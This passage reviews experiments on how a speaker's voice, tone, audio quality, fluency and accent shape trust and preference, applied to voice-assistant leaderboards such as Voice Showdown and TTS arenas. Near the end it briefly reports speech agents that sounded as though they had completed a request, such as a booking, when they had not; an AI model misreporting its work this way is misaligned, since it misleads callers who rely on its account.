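Torre, Carrigan and colleagues tested whether people would take a speaker's advice, which is a more typical response to a voice assistant than investing money. Visitors to a science museum in Dublin imagined that they had crash-landed on the moon and ranked six objects, including a rope, a heater and a life raft, by their importance for survival. An animated man then argued for a different order, commenting on each object, and the visitors ranked the objects again.

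The researchers measured the character's influence by how many pairs of objects he and the visitor still ranked in opposite orders at the end, with fewer pairs meaning more influence. His ranking of the six objects always reversed 10 of the 15 pairs in the visitor's first ranking. One actor, recorded both smiling and neutral, provided the character's voice and face, so the researchers could combine a smiling voice with a neutral face or the reverse.

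The character's expression had no overall effect on whether visitors took his advice, either among the 597 who saw and heard him or among the 78 who only heard him. In the audio-only group, a smiling voice left an estimated 0.6 more pairs in disagreement, with a plausible range from 0.5 fewer to 1.6 more, so a large benefit from smiling is unlikely. A third group of 101 saw his face and read his words as subtitles, and they followed his advice more when his face was neutral than when it was smiling.

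Visitors rated the character more trustworthy when he had a smiling face and a neutral voice than when both his face and voice were smiling. A separate online test may explain why. When people heard only the voice, the smile made it seem more positive. When they could also see the face, only the face affected how positive the character seemed. The smiling voice just made him seem more excited, which doesn't suit a discussion of survival after a crash.

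The researchers deliberately chose objects with both advantages and disadvantages, so following the advice was not necessarily a mistake. The experiment tests whether a smile makes advice more persuasive, but can't show whether it makes bad advice seem good.

### Product reviews in different tones

Experiments with voice assistants have relied more on what people say they would do. Pias, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Perceived Tone, Age, and Gender on Voice Assistant Persuasiveness*, asked 335 people to imagine shopping with an assistant. Each participant heard one type of synthetic voice read 12- to 17-second reviews of six household products. The voice read positive reviews in a cheerful or neutral tone, and negative reviews in a neutral tone or a sad or frustrated one. After each review, participants rated how likely they were to buy the product. At the end, they rated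 the voice and the assistant.

People found cheerful and neutral voices more persuasive than gloomy ones, but cheerful voices did no better than neutral ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show that warmth strengthens a recommendation. For negative reviews, a neutral voice put people off the product more effectively than a gloomy one.

In *Building Trust Through Voice*, a second analysis of the same experiment, Pias, Freel and colleagues (2024) propose that tone affects trust by making the voice more or less attractive. They used mediation analysis, estimating how much tone changes attractiveness and how much trust rises with attractiveness, then multiplying the two. The product was 0.18 (standard error 0.04), clearly above zero. Here too, positive and neutral tones did about equally well.

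The experimenters controlled the tone, so the finding that tone affects how attractive a voice seems is fairly secure. The link from attractiveness to trust is only a correlation between two ratings from the same people, which could also come from a halo effect or from trust making the voice seem more attractive.

The cheerful voices read only positive reviews and the gloomy ones only negative reviews, so comparing them also can't separate the effect of the voice from that of the words. Only the comparisons with a neutral voice keep the words constant. Even these don't establish meaning (b), because participants never rated the accuracy of the reviews. The closest measure is how likely participants said they were to buy, but they were only imagining the purchase and risked nothing.

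The participants' comments help explain why the cheerful voice did not rate higher on average. Some found it authentic and the neutral voice boring. Others thought the neutral voice sounded objective, and one suspected that an enthusiastic speaker was trying to sell something. Strong preferences in opposite directions can therefore average out to no difference, and the result of a vote between two voices would depend on which listeners took part.

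### Does warmth suit some roles better than others?

People may want a different voice when checking a fact than when seeking comfort. Pias, Huang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which qualities other than warmth led people to trust or believe a voice more. An urgent tone increased trust in a voice agent during an emergency, and people judged synthetic voices more truthful when the voices spoke as if debating than as if telling a story.

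For factual statements, sounding sure may matter more than sounding warm. In *Does Speech Prosody Shape Social Perception Equally for AI and Human Voices?*, Chen, Pell and Jiang (2025) had eight people read statements about geography and trivia in a confident and a doubtful tone, and used AI copies of their voices to produce the same statements. Forty Chinese listeners rated the 320 recordings on 16 scales, including trustworthiness, friendliness and emotional richness. Confident delivery improved ratings of both human and AI voices, but improved them more for the AI voices.

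Listeners found human speakers more socially appealing when they sounded more expressive, but the researchers found no such link for the AI voices. They suggest that listeners treat AI voices as outsiders and don't expect social skill from them. Alternatively, the AI copies, which listeners rated as less rich in emotion, may have varied too little in expressiveness for a link to appear.

Chen, Pell and Jiang argue that designers should give informational assistants a different delivery from companion assistants. This is plausible, but all the statements in their study were factual, so they did not test the companion role. They also asked for impressions of the speaker, not whether the statements were true. If confident delivery makes an AI voice seem more trustworthy regardless of accuracy, it could do more harm in an informational role than warmth would.

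The evidence from personal roles is limited and does not clearly favour a livelier voice. *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Maxim and colleagues in which a virtual human delivered a mental health intervention. They matched how extroverted its voice sounded to how extroverted the participant was, expecting people to respond better to a voice like their own. Matching did not make the intervention more effective, and participants' ratings depended mainly on their own extroversion.

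## Does speech that is easier to hear make its content seem better?

Delivery can also affect a vote by making a reply easier or harder to take in. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency, and people often mistake it for a quality of the message. A clear voice could therefore make an answer seem better even to listeners who don't find the voice warm.

Bild, Redman and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sound and Credibility in the Virtual Court* that people notice when something is hard to follow but are less sensitive to where the difficulty comes from. They usually attribute it to whatever they are concentrating on, which tends to be the content. A listener who struggles with an echo may therefore conclude that the argument is weak.

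Ease of understanding is often a sensible guide to the quality of a message, because muddled messages and claims that contradict what the listener knows are harder to follow. In USC's *The soundness of science depends on the audio quality* (2018), the psychologist Norbert Schwarz adds that people associate ease with familiar information that has no logical problems. Ease misleads them when it has nothing to do with the content. In a 1999 experiment by Reber and Schwarz, people were less likely to believe a statement when its print contrasted poorly with the background.

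Schwarz (2020) distinguishes how easy something is to see or hear from how easy it is to understand. Speech can be easy to process because the recording is clean, the speaker doesn't hesitate, or the accent is familiar. Listeners normally can't learn anything about a speaker's knowledge from poor recording quality, but they may learn something from hesitation, and many believe they can from an accent. The effects of hesitation and accent are therefore harder to attribute to processing fluency alone.

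### A clean signal

Newman and Schwarz (2018), in *Good Sound, Good Research*, tested whether sound quality changes what people think of science. They showed 97 people clips of two conference talks, one with good sound and one with poor sound. Another 99 people heard clips of radio interviews with a geneticist and a physicist. The words were the same whether the sound was good or poor, but poor sound lowered ratings of both the researchers and their research. According to USC, people who watched the talk with poor sound thought the speaker less intelligent and less likeable, and the research less important. The importance rating is the clearest sign that sound quality affected how people judged the content, although it doesn't show whether they thought the research was correct.

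Bild and colleagues came closer to testing belief. They ran three experiments on witness evidence, with 593 people in total. In one, listeners imagined they were jurors and heard two boys describe a trip to the cinema and a visit to the doctor. The researchers added an echo to one recording, cleaned up the other, and varied which boy had the echo.

The echo made a boy much harder to understand, cutting ratings of ease from 4.1 to 2.0 on a five-point scale. His average rating for credibility, reliability and trustworthiness fell far less, from 4.07 to 3.72. For this smaller drop, Bild and colleagues report a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings) of 0.32, although their averages and standard deviations imply about 0.40.

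Despite the echo, the words were evidently audible to people who made the effort to listen. In another experiment, people heard the same recordings and then judged whether each of 20 statements matched the testimony. They recognised 72% of the true statements after clear sound and 66% after the echo, and wrongly accepted 32% and 38% of the false ones. However, the echo reduced accuracy mainly when people heard it in the first recording, before they knew that a memory test would follow. It made little difference when they expected a test. Bild and colleagues suggest that listeners pay less attention to a witness who seems less credible.

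The third experiment largely removed the problem of missed words. Participants read about a driver who had hit a child outside a school, and rated the driver's guilt from 0 to 100. They then heard a prosecution witness and a defence witness, one of them with an echo, say how far away the car had been, and rated guilt again. The analysis included only the 118 of 205 participants who could report both distances.

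These listeners still found the clear witness more accurate, reliable and trustworthy (d = 0.55), and their guilt ratings shifted modestly towards that witness's side. The accuracy ratings alone showed the same pattern. This is good evidence for meaning (b), in which delivery makes the content seem better than it is, because the researchers swapped which witness had the echo and kept the words the same. The task also resembles a vote between two spoken replies, since listeners hear two speakers on the same question and decide which to believe. But the experiment didn't test whether people overlook a known error when the speech is clear.

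The same effect appears in judgments of humour. In two experiments in *Can a noisy venue be bad for comedy?*, listeners found the same joke and the same comedian less funny when the recording had café noise in the background. The correlation Broukhim and colleagues found between audio and content ratings of AI replies fits this pattern.

Sound quality can also affect a practical decision about a speaker. For *Audiovisual quality impacts assessments of job candidates in video interviews*, Fiechter, Fealing and colleagues (2018) made four simulated Skype interviews for a legal secretary job. Each of 97 people saw two in good quality and two with frozen pictures, a distorting filter and background static. Viewers could still hear every word. On average, they rated the candidates in the good videos 6.91 out of 10 for hireability and the others 6.31. A second experiment found almost the same gap,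 and the combined effect size was d = 0.44.

Across both experiments, 162 people gave their highest rating to candidates from only one kind of video, and 64% of them favoured the good videos. Likeability ratings barely differed (6.96 against 6.72), so this preference did not arise mainly because good quality made the candidates more pleasant. Hireability depends on both the person and the answers, so it is unclear whether video quality changed how people judged the answers. The researchers also changed picture and sound together, so the effect cannot be attributed to sound alone.

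Walter-Terrill, Ongchoco and Scholl (2025) played human or computer voices to more than 5,100 people recruited online, according to Scientific American's *To Win Trust and Admiration, Fix Your Microphone*. The speaker was applying for a job, looking for a partner or describing a car accident. They changed only the sound, so that some recordings were clear and others had the tinny sound of a cheap microphone. Listeners rated the tinny voices less hireable, datable, credible and intelligent. Most of these ratings are about the speaker, though credibility may include the account of the accident.

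The effect held for obviously computer-generated voices, according to Michigan Public's *Speaking into a microphone?*, so it is relevant to AI replies. *Replication of Superficial Auditory (Dis)fluency Biases Higher-Level Social Judgment* (Barnstone, 2025) lists the original effects on hireability as 0.35 for a human voice and 0.43 for a computer voice. The effect on perceived intelligence, which the Yale team measured with the computer voice, was 0.20.

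Barnstone repeated the job-application experiments with the original recordings and did not find the effect. The 217 people analyzed gave clear recordings an average hireability rating of 68.4 out of 100 and tinny ones 66.5 (d = 0.14). The margin of error extends to a d of about 0.4, so the true effect could still be as large as the original one for the human voice. Barnstone also excluded 18 people who said they had understood unusually little, and who may have been the most affected by the distortion. Ratings differed more between voices than between microphones, averaging 74 for the human voice and 59 for the computer one.

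Each listener in the microphone experiments heard only one recording, whereas listeners in the studies of scientists, witnesses and job candidates heard both good and poor audio. Hearing both probably makes the difference more noticeable, as with pitch, so audio quality may have more influence on people who choose between two replies.

Besides making speech harder to hear, bad connections may harm impressions in other ways. In *Video call glitches trigger uncanniness and harm consequential life outcomes*, Brucks, Rifkin and Johnson (2025) argue that glitches spoil the illusion of face-to-face contact and make a call feel eerie. Nature Asia (2025) reports that 77% of people who watched a smooth medical consultation felt confident about working with the clinician, compared with 61% when the call had connection problems. Much of the eeriness comes from distorted faces and sound that doesn't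 match the picture, so this explanation applies less well to a reply that people only hear.

### What happened when researchers warned people

If people blame the content because they overlook what really makes it difficult, pointing out the source should help. Fiechter and colleagues tested this in their second experiment. Before the first interview, they told 96 new participants that the videos would vary in quality and that research had shown quality to affect assessments of candidates, and asked them not to let it bias them. The gap in hireability ratings was 0.56 points, compared with 0.60 without the warning.

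The warning may have failed because people did not notice the influence as it happened. Fiechter and colleagues also suggest that participants may have thought the penalty was fair, since a serious candidate might be expected to test the connection beforehand. Participants also had to press a button whenever one appeared on the screen, which may have left them less attention for correcting their judgments.

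Fiechter and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which making people aware of the problem reduced the effect of fluency, and two in which it did not. Brown (2025), in *Zoom and Gloom*, tried instructions that drew attention to differences in audio quality and instructions that explained what caused them, but neither made much difference. When Brown asked people directly, they recognised the influence of audio quality but thought that others were more vulnerable to it than they were.

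Telling raters to ignore the sound of a reply is therefore unlikely to be enough to keep it from affecting how they rate the content. But when raters are asked which assistant they would rather use, they have no reason to ignore the sound, because poor sound is a fault in a voice assistant.

### A speaker who doesn't hesitate

A polished speaker can make people feel that they have learned more than they have. In a 2013 experiment by Carpenter and colleagues, students watched an instructor give the same lecture either confidently or with awkward pauses while hunched over her notes. Those who saw the confident version thought they had learned more, but they did no better on a test.

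The instructor's posture and eye contact could have caused that result. *The Impact of Lecture Fluency and Technology Fluency on Students' Online Learning* (Witherby and Carpenter, 2022) removed both by using an instructor whom students heard but didn't see. She narrated the same 22-minute slide lecture twice, once fluently and once with pauses, stumbles and frequent "ums". Students watched one version online, rated it and took a 20-question test. The averages below come from the larger of two experiments, which had 214 students.

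| Measure | Fluent lecture | Halting lecture |
|---|---|---|
| Test score (%) | 56 | 55 |
| Score students predicted (%) | 54 | 52 |
| How well they felt they had learned (1–5) | 2.76 | 2.36 |
| How effective the instructor was (1–5) | 3.52 | 2.84 |
| How knowledgeable the instructor was (1–5) | 4.55 | 4.04 |
| How prepared the instructor was (1–5) | 4.46 | 3.35 |
| Audio quality (0–100) | 82 | 71 |

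Fluent delivery had its largest effects on ratings of the instructor, but it also made students feel that they had learned more. It did not reliably change their interest in the material, and they did not predict significantly higher test scores. Only about a third said that the instructor had strongly influenced their prediction. Asking for a specific prediction may have turned their attention to the material.

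Not every study found equal test scores. Witherby and Carpenter mention one, by Wilford and colleagues, in which the lecturer's fluency also affected what students learned. In a real course, students might also be more willing to keep watching a fluent lecturer, and their preference would then have a practical benefit.

Students gave the halting lecture a lower rating for audio quality, although nobody had degraded the recording. Listeners apparently don't separate how well someone speaks from how good the recording is. Questionnaire items about audio quality may therefore partly measure how confident a voice sounds.

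Hesitation often reflects real uncertainty, so students had some reason to think the halting instructor less knowledgeable, and difficulty in processing her speech may not explain their lower ratings. Hesitation also makes synthetic speech sound less sure. *Fillers in Spoken Language Understanding* (2023), a survey of research on words such as "um", describes a 2022 study in which synthetic speech sounded most confident without fillers and least confident with fillers in the middle of an utterance.

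Developers sometimes add fillers to make speech more natural, and this could make a correct answer sound uncertain. But hesitant speech does not always reduce trust. In *Eyewitness testimony by individuals who stammer*, mock jurors judged witnesses who stammered to be less confident than other witnesses, but more likeable and trustworthy, and just as capable. The jurors may have seen the stammer as a trait of the person rather than a sign of doubt about the evidence.

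### A familiar accent

Listeners may rate a speaker with a foreign accent lower because they hold a stereotype about the speaker's group, find the speech hard to understand, or both. They can also judge the content more harshly. Bild and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Lev-Ari and Keysar in which people thought statements were less likely to be true when they heard them in a foreign accent, though that result alone doesn't show which of these reasons explains the effect.

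*Comprehension under threat* gives one argument that stereotypes can't be the whole explanation. Listeners tend to rate speakers with stronger accents worse, even though a mild accent is enough to reveal that someone is foreign. This is suggestive, but a strong accent might also make a speaker seem more typical of the group, which would bring the stereotype to mind more easily.

Teló, O'Brien and Trofimovich (2026) compared the two explanations statistically in *Essentialist beliefs about accented speakers moderate the effect of processing fluency*. They recorded eight men, four native English speakers and four native Spanish speakers, giving scripted answers to a job interview question. In Calgary, 192 listeners rated how strong each speaker's accent was, how easy he was to understand and how likely they would be to hire him.

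A speaker whom listeners found 10 points easier to understand, on a 100-point scale, scored about 4 points higher for employability. The strength of the accent did not predict employability once the analysis accounted for ease of understanding. Being hard to understand also counted slightly more against speakers when listeners believed that accents reveal what people are like and that speakers can change them.

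These findings don't rule out stereotypes as a cause, because listeners themselves rated how easy the speech was to understand. *Comprehension under threat* reports that people who see outsiders as more threatening also find accented speech harder to understand. Prejudice could therefore lower the rating of ease first and then the rating of the speaker, and a statistical analysis would attribute both to difficulty.

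An experiment by Dragojevic and Giles avoids this problem by varying background noise. As described in *Exposure to nonnative-accented speech reduces listening effort and improves social judgments*, by Rovetti, Sumantry and Russo (2023), listeners heard stories from a native English speaker and a speaker with a Punjabi accent. Louder noise made the speech harder to process, worsened listeners' mood and lowered their ratings of the speaker's competence, but not of the speaker's warmth. Noise gives no information about a speaker's group, so difficulty can evidently harm impressions even without a stereotype.

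Practice can make speech easier to understand. Rovetti and colleagues had 112 students listen to sentences in background noise, spoken by a native speaker and by a speaker with a Mandarin accent. Listening to the accented speaker soon took no more effort than listening to the native one. Both speakers also seemed more competent as the experiment went on, and better understanding and lower effort statistically accounted for the rise. A single vote on an unfamiliar voice may therefore be less favorable than the one people would give after a few minutes of use.

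Apart from Lev-Ari and Keysar's truth ratings, these accent results are about the speaker, but unfamiliar voices can also lower opinions of what the speaker is describing. *Gender-Ambiguous Voices and Social Disfluency* (2024) reports five experiments in which 3,684 people rated products less favourably when the narrator sounded neither clearly male nor clearly female. The best explanation was that such voices were unfamiliar to listeners. Different voices are familiar to different listeners, so the same synthetic voice could raise a reply's ratings with one group of raters and lower them with another.

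## How far does the voice alone move votes between speech systems?

Systems on a leaderboard differ in their answers, speed and mistakes as well as their sound, so a ranking can't show how many votes are due to the voice. Comparing different voices from the same system is a cleaner test. Most commercial systems offer a choice of voices, and a developer can switch between them without changing the underlying model.

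Two sources from 2026 found large differences between voices from the same system. Girard and colleagues used identical words, and Scale used real conversations on Voice Showdown.

### The same words in 48 voices

Girard and colleagues used 120 customer-service replies, each 8 to 30 words long, from 97 actors. The six TTS systems read the transcripts without any information about the conversation. Each system supplied eight voices, half of them female. For each actor, the researchers randomly picked one voice from each system to speak all of that actor's replies, matching the actor's sex where they knew it.

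They passed every clip, including the actors' recordings, through a simulated phone line and set them all to the same level. This reduced differences in sound quality, which can affect ratings on their own.

The 199 listeners who compared systems with actors picked the system in 19% of trials when judging human-likeness and 36% when choosing whom to talk to, so a voice can evidently be good to talk to without passing for a person. Results varied by system. Cartesia's voices did best on the second question, where listeners chose them about as often as the actors (49%).

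Another 455 listeners compared the systems with one another. The table shows how often four of the systems would beat an average system, according to the researchers' statistical model.

| System | Sounds more like a person | Preferable to talk to |
|---|---|---|
| Rime | 68% | 49% |
| Deepgram | 55% | 40% |
| ElevenLabs | 51% | 61% |
| Google | 33% | 49% |

The change for ElevenLabs could be due to chance, but the other three changes were statistically significant. A leaderboard based on which voice sounds more natural could therefore rank systems differently from one based on which voice people prefer, although Cartesia ranked at or near the top on both questions and OpenAI ranked last on both.

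To separate the effect of the voice from that of the system, Girard and colleagues extended the Bradley–Terry model. They treated the strength of each clip as a sum:

strength = system + voice + individual clip + listener's own view of the system.

The estimated standard deviation among voices within a system, divided by the standard deviation of the six system strengths, was 0.82 for human-likeness (95% interval 0.56 to 1.04) and 0.73 for conversational preference (0.49 to 0.93). A ratio of 1 would mean that voices within a system differ as much as the systems themselves, so the choice of voice mattered about three-quarters as much as the choice of system.

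Some systems had much more consistent voices than others. The standard deviation in human-likeness was below 0.01 across Google's voices and 0.84 across Deepgram's. A Deepgram voice one standard deviation above the system's average would beat an average Deepgram voice about 70% of the time when both spoke the same words.

This is a problem for benchmarks that use only one or two voices per system. Suppose an evaluator picks one voice at random from each system. With a ratio of 0.73, the voices add 0.73², or about 0.53, units of variance for every unit from the systems. About 35% of the variation in the systems' scores would then come from the choice of voices. Averaging two voices per system would cut that share to 21%, and averaging eight would cut it to 6%.

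Collecting more votes only makes the scores more precise for the voices tested. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro TTS leads with a score of 1129 and a margin of error of only 3 points, based on 46,023 comparisons. But each system used its recommended default voice settings, and the margin doesn't measure how much the score would change with other voices.

Design Arena's *Audio Realism Benchmark* uses one female and one male voice per model, though its organisers acknowledge that the voice can matter as much as the model. They look first for the voice that each provider describes as most conversational, then for a warm or natural one, and use a neutral voice only as a last resort. This is a reasonable way to test the voices that customers are likely to choose, but if listeners favour warmth, a provider with no warm voice will rank lower even if its technology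 is just as good.

### Pace, pauses and pitch variation

Girard and colleagues also measured seven features of delivery in each clip and tested which predicted listeners' choices. On both questions, listeners tended to favour faster speech and fewer pauses between clauses. When choosing whom to talk to, they also favoured more pitch variation and a pitch that fell more steeply over the last word.

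Only the effect of pitch variation differed reliably between the two questions. The odds ratio for choosing a clip with one standard deviation more pitch variation than the other was 1.25 times as large for conversational preference as for human-likeness (95% interval 1.10 to 1.41). For example, if that extra variation left listeners evenly split on which agent sounded more human, about 56% would rather talk to the agent with more varied pitch.

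This suggests that a livelier voice can win votes without sounding more human. Livelier voices may not seem more trustworthy either, since pitch variation did not affect trust in the voices that Schirmer and colleagues recorded. But the preference for faster speech and falling endings matches the pattern that Goupil and colleagues' listeners heard as certain and honest. Some listeners may have preferred an agent that sounded sure of itself, but nobody asked them about this.

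These associations don't prove that pace or pitch variation caused the choices. The researchers compared existing voices, and a lively voice may also have a pleasant timbre or clearer pronunciation. The associations between clips held when the analysis accounted for differences between systems, so they don't arise merely because the better systems speak faster. To establish the cause, an experimenter would need to change only the pitch variation of a single voice. The researchers also didn't measure warmth, so their results support a preference for lively voices more directly than one for warm voices.

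Girard and colleagues tried three neural networks, UTMOS, UTMOSv2 and NISQA, that developers use to predict how natural people will find a clip. None reliably predicted which agent listeners would rather talk to. Clips with higher UTMOS or UTMOSv2 scores were less likely to win on human-likeness, and all three networks scored the human actors below every TTS system. The networks did no better on the original audio, so the phone effect alone does not explain the failure.

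### A 30-point gap between two voices of one model

Voice Showdown tests voices in ordinary use, where the answers differ too. The platform also sends fewer than 5% of spoken prompts to a second model and lets the user compare the two replies. Gosai and colleagues explain that users might recognise the model they have been talking to by its voice, so the platform gives that model a different voice for the comparison. It also matches the two voices by gender and starts both replies at the same time, so that neither model gains from responding faster. Users can read a transcript of each reply as well as listen.

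According to the technology news site VentureBeat, the platform switches the user to the winning model for the rest of the conversation after the vote. This gives people a reason to choose the model they want to talk to.

The main ranking combines the votes for all of a model's voices into one score. When Gosai and colleagues analyzed the voices individually, they found that the win rates of one model's best and worst voices differed by 30 percentage points. VentureBeat attributes this gap entirely to how the voices sound, because both used the same model.

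That is probably right for most of the gap, but the comparison is less controlled than Girard and colleagues' because the two voices did not speak the same words to the same people. The platform tends to pair systems when the result is uncertain, so one voice may have faced stronger opponents. A voice may also suit some languages better than others, and over a third of the comparisons were not in English. Because a speech-to-speech model produces both the words and the voice, changing the voice might also slightly change the answers.

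An example shows how large a 30-point gap could be on a leaderboard. Scale gives only the difference, so suppose that the best voice wins 65% of its votes and the worst wins 35%, against opponents of equal strength. On the conventional Elo scale, a win rate of p corresponds to a lead of

400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)).

The best voice is then about 107.5 points above its opponents and the worst about 107.5 below, a gap of 215 points. At launch in March 2026, the six speech-to-speech models spanned only 140 points, from 1060 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio to 920 for GPT Realtime 1.5. Changing a single model's voice could therefore have shifted its score by more than the gap between first and last place.

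This calculation counts a tie as half a win and assumes that both voices face the same mix of opponents. A 30-percentage-point difference in win rates gives the smallest Elo gap when the rates are evenly spaced around 50%. Rates of 80% and 50% would give a larger gap of 241 points. Elo scores are only a rough guide to particular match-ups. With a 42-point lead over GPT Realtime 1.5, GPT Realtime should win 56% of their comparisons, but Gosai and colleagues report that it won about three-quarters.

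A more serious problem is that picking the best and worst voices exaggerates the difference between them. If eight voices were equally good and got 100 votes each, the luckiest would still finish about 14 percentage points ahead of the unluckiest on average. With 400 votes each, the difference would be about 7 points. Scale also reported the gap for only one model, which may have been the one with the largest gap. If the true difference were 20 points instead of 30, with win rates of 60% and 40%, it would equal 141 Elo points, almost the same as the gap between the first and last models.

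Girard and colleagues' ratio is a better guide to a typical system because it is based on the spread of all the voices. If both voices and systems follow a bell curve, a ratio of 0.73 implies that the best and worst of eight voices would typically be about 80% as far apart as the best and worst of six systems. Scale's result is therefore plausible for a model with unusually uneven voices, but probably not typical.

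### The reasons users gave

Users' reasons for rejecting a reply suggest that voice is only one of several things that decide a vote. Qwen 3 Omni and Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio lost votes mainly because of how they sounded. For GPT Realtime 1.5, 51% of failures involved mishearing the user, and Grok Voice's failures were spread evenly across the three reasons. Gemini was statistically tied for first place, so a model can lead the ranking even if sound is its main weakness.

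The reasons for failure also changed with the length of the conversation and the prompt. Poor content accounted for 23% of failures in the first turn of a conversation, but 43% from the eleventh turn onwards. The most common failure was mishearing (38%) on prompts shorter than 10 seconds and poor content (31%) on prompts longer than 40 seconds. Rankings based on short exchanges may therefore give less weight to the quality of answers than rankings based on long ones.

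Each model's best voices lost mostly because the model had misheard the user or answered incompletely. Gosai and colleagues conclude that once a voice sounds good enough, understanding and completeness decide which reply wins. However, the same pattern could appear even if sound mattered just as much among the best voices. A voice that people like will rarely lose because of its sound, so other reasons will make up a larger share of its losses.

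Suppose a model loses 30 comparisons in every 100 because of its answers or mishearing, whichever voice it uses. With its worst voice, it loses another 35 because of how it sounds, and with its best voice, another 5. Sound explains 54% of the losses with the worst voice and 14% with the best. Switching from the worst voice to the best moves 30 votes in every 100, even though the content is equally good.

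### Newer comparisons between systems

Since Voice Showdown launched, benchmarks have begun to separate the appeal of particular voices from the rest of a system's performance. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* describes two arenas where listeners cast the same kind of vote. In the Provider Voice Arena, each system normally speaks in eight of its own voices. In the Controlled Voice Arena, all the systems clone the same eight professional voices for English, so listeners compare two imitations of one speaker.

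If a system ranks much higher with its own voices than with the cloned ones, part of its position probably comes from how appealing its own voices are, although it might also be poor at cloning. Delivery can still differ between systems that use the same cloned voices, because each system sets its own pace, pauses and emphasis.

Small differences in appeal could reorder the leading systems. In a mid-2026 version of Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard*, which ranks 92 systems in their own voices, the top nine were within 40 points. A 40-point lead means winning 56% of votes.

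Askable Labs (2026) compared 17 TTS systems with recordings of real people, using 100 quotes from user interviews. Eight systems scored above the human recordings, whereas no system clearly beat the actors in Girard and colleagues' experiment. Much of this difference probably comes from the recordings. Some interviews contained crackle, echo or crying babies, and human clips lost 138 of the 180 comparisons in which raters complained about their recording quality. The interviewees also often described emotional events in a matter-of-fact tone, while Girard and colleagues' actors were playing a role.

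Before giving an overall preference, Askable's raters scored each clip for naturalness, pronunciation accuracy, and how well the emotion and tone suited the words. Emotion and tone had 46% of the weight in predicting the preference, naturalness 35%, and accuracy 19%. These weights come from correlations, and raters may have chosen a preference to match the scores they had just given. Askable also picked quotes for their emotional content, so tone would probably matter less for a factual answer.

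In their comments, raters complained more often about flat delivery (1,128 times) than about the wrong emotion (500) or too much emotion (452). Some found the breathy voice of Cartesia's Sonic 3.5 appealing, while others found it inappropriate. A developer who kept making a voice more expressive would therefore eventually lose votes.

In live calls, response speed may also influence votes. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) reports that systems that began speaking sooner generally ranked higher. The leader took 0.96 seconds to start, and the lowest-ranked system took 1.54. Faster systems may also be better in other ways, so speed may not be what won the votes. Task success correlates only weakly with the ranking, at about 0.28 across the 21 systems on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard.

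### Why these votes can't show that people misjudge the answers

Girard and colleagues' results strongly support meaning (a), that listeners enjoy some voices more than others. Voice Showdown suggests that this preference still affects votes when the answers differ and people ask about things they care about.

Neither source can establish meaning (b), that a voice makes the content seem better than it is. In Girard and colleagues' trials, neither reply could be more accurate than the other, and nobody rated the content. In Voice Showdown, the answers could differ in quality, but 81% of the prompts were conversational or open-ended, so most had no correct answer to check the votes against. Users could have produced the 30-point gap by choosing the voice they liked while knowing the answers were equally good, or by mistaking a pleasant voice for a better answer.

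In Askable's accuracy ratings, the human recordings had the third-lowest score of the 18 sets of clips, even though the transcripts came from those same recordings. Raters may have mistaken noise or mumbling for wrong words, much as the listeners in the echo experiments blamed the witness. But Askable's raters were judging whether the speech matched the transcript, not whether the transcript was true.

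The task failures in live calls are not evidence for (b) either. Artificial Analysis notes that some conversations sounded as though the model had completed a request when it had not. A caller who is falsely told that a table is booked would be misled even if the voice were dull.

Scale could look for (b) in data it already collects. If the prompts are similar, a model's answers should be about equally complete in all its voices. If users called its answers insufficient in a larger share of all comparisons when it used its least popular voice, the voice might have affected how they judged the content. Even then, some users might tick that box only to justify rejecting a voice they disliked.

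## Does delivery change how raters score the content of a reply?

Researchers have to ask people to rate the answer itself to learn whether a voice makes it seem better than it is. The few studies that do this suggest that people score a reply somewhat higher when they hear it than when they read it. It is less clear that a warm voice raises the score more than a flat one, and no published experiment seems to have compared warm and flat voices on answers with known errors.

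### The same replies, read or heard

The most detailed comparison comes from Broukhim and colleagues. They took 100 exchanges from PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people had rated the replies of 21 language models. Each exchange had two competing replies. The researchers used a single synthetic voice, Kokoro "af_heart", to record all 200 replies, then randomly assigned new raters to read or listen. After exclusions, 48 readers and 46 listeners remained, and each reply had about nine ratings from each group.

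Both groups read the earlier conversation on screen, then read or heard the two replies one after the other. They scored the content of each reply and chose a winner or a tie. Listeners also scored the audio.

Listeners' content scores averaged 7.3 points higher than the scores PRISM users had given the same replies, while readers' scores differed by 0.4 points. Comparing listeners with readers is fairer, because only the PRISM users had taken part in the conversations. Listeners scored the replies 6.2 points higher than readers did (95% interval 1.1 to 11.3).

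The words were the same and listeners were chosen at random, so hearing the replies probably caused the higher scores. This resembles meaning (b), in which delivery makes content seem better than it is, but the appeal of the voice may not be the reason. Listeners can't glance back at a doubtful sentence. Speech can also make a system seem more human, as *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) found in an online experiment with 2,165 people. If hearing raises the scores of both replies equally, it doesn't change which one scores higher.

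### How much of the disagreement is noise?

Broukhim and colleagues also checked whether readers and listeners preferred the same replies. For each prompt, they averaged each group's scores and counted the higher-scoring reply as that group's winner. The two groups had the same winner on 53 of the 100 prompts, barely more than the 50 expected by chance.

Readers' and listeners' ratings produced different winners on nearly half the prompts, but people who had all read the same text disagreed about as often, so this doesn't mean that listening changed those preferences. An average of nine ratings is imprecise, and a reply counts as the winner whether it leads by a tenth of a point or by 40 points. To measure the noise, the researchers took 30 of the prompts, randomly split each group in half, and compared the halves' winners. Two halves of the readers agreed on 54% of prompts, and two halves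 of the listeners on 56%.

Half a group is only four or five people, so whole groups should agree more often than halves. If the rating gaps between replies follow a bell curve, and two groups' average gaps correlate at ρ, the chance that they pick the same winner is

1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π.

Working backwards gives a correlation between the half-groups' average gaps of about 0.13 for readers and 0.20 for listeners. Doubling the number of raters raises these to about 0.24 and 0.33. If readers and listeners had identical underlying preferences, the two groups' average gaps would then correlate at about 0.28, and the groups would agree on 59% of prompts.

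The observed 53% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so on this estimate, listening may have had no effect on preferences. But raters agreed less on those 30 prompts than on the full set, so the expected agreement for all 100 prompts is probably above 59%.

Near-ties add to the disagreement between readers and listeners. Raters declared a tie in about a third of the trials on those 30 prompts. Agreement rose when the researchers counted only prompts with a large gap in both groups.

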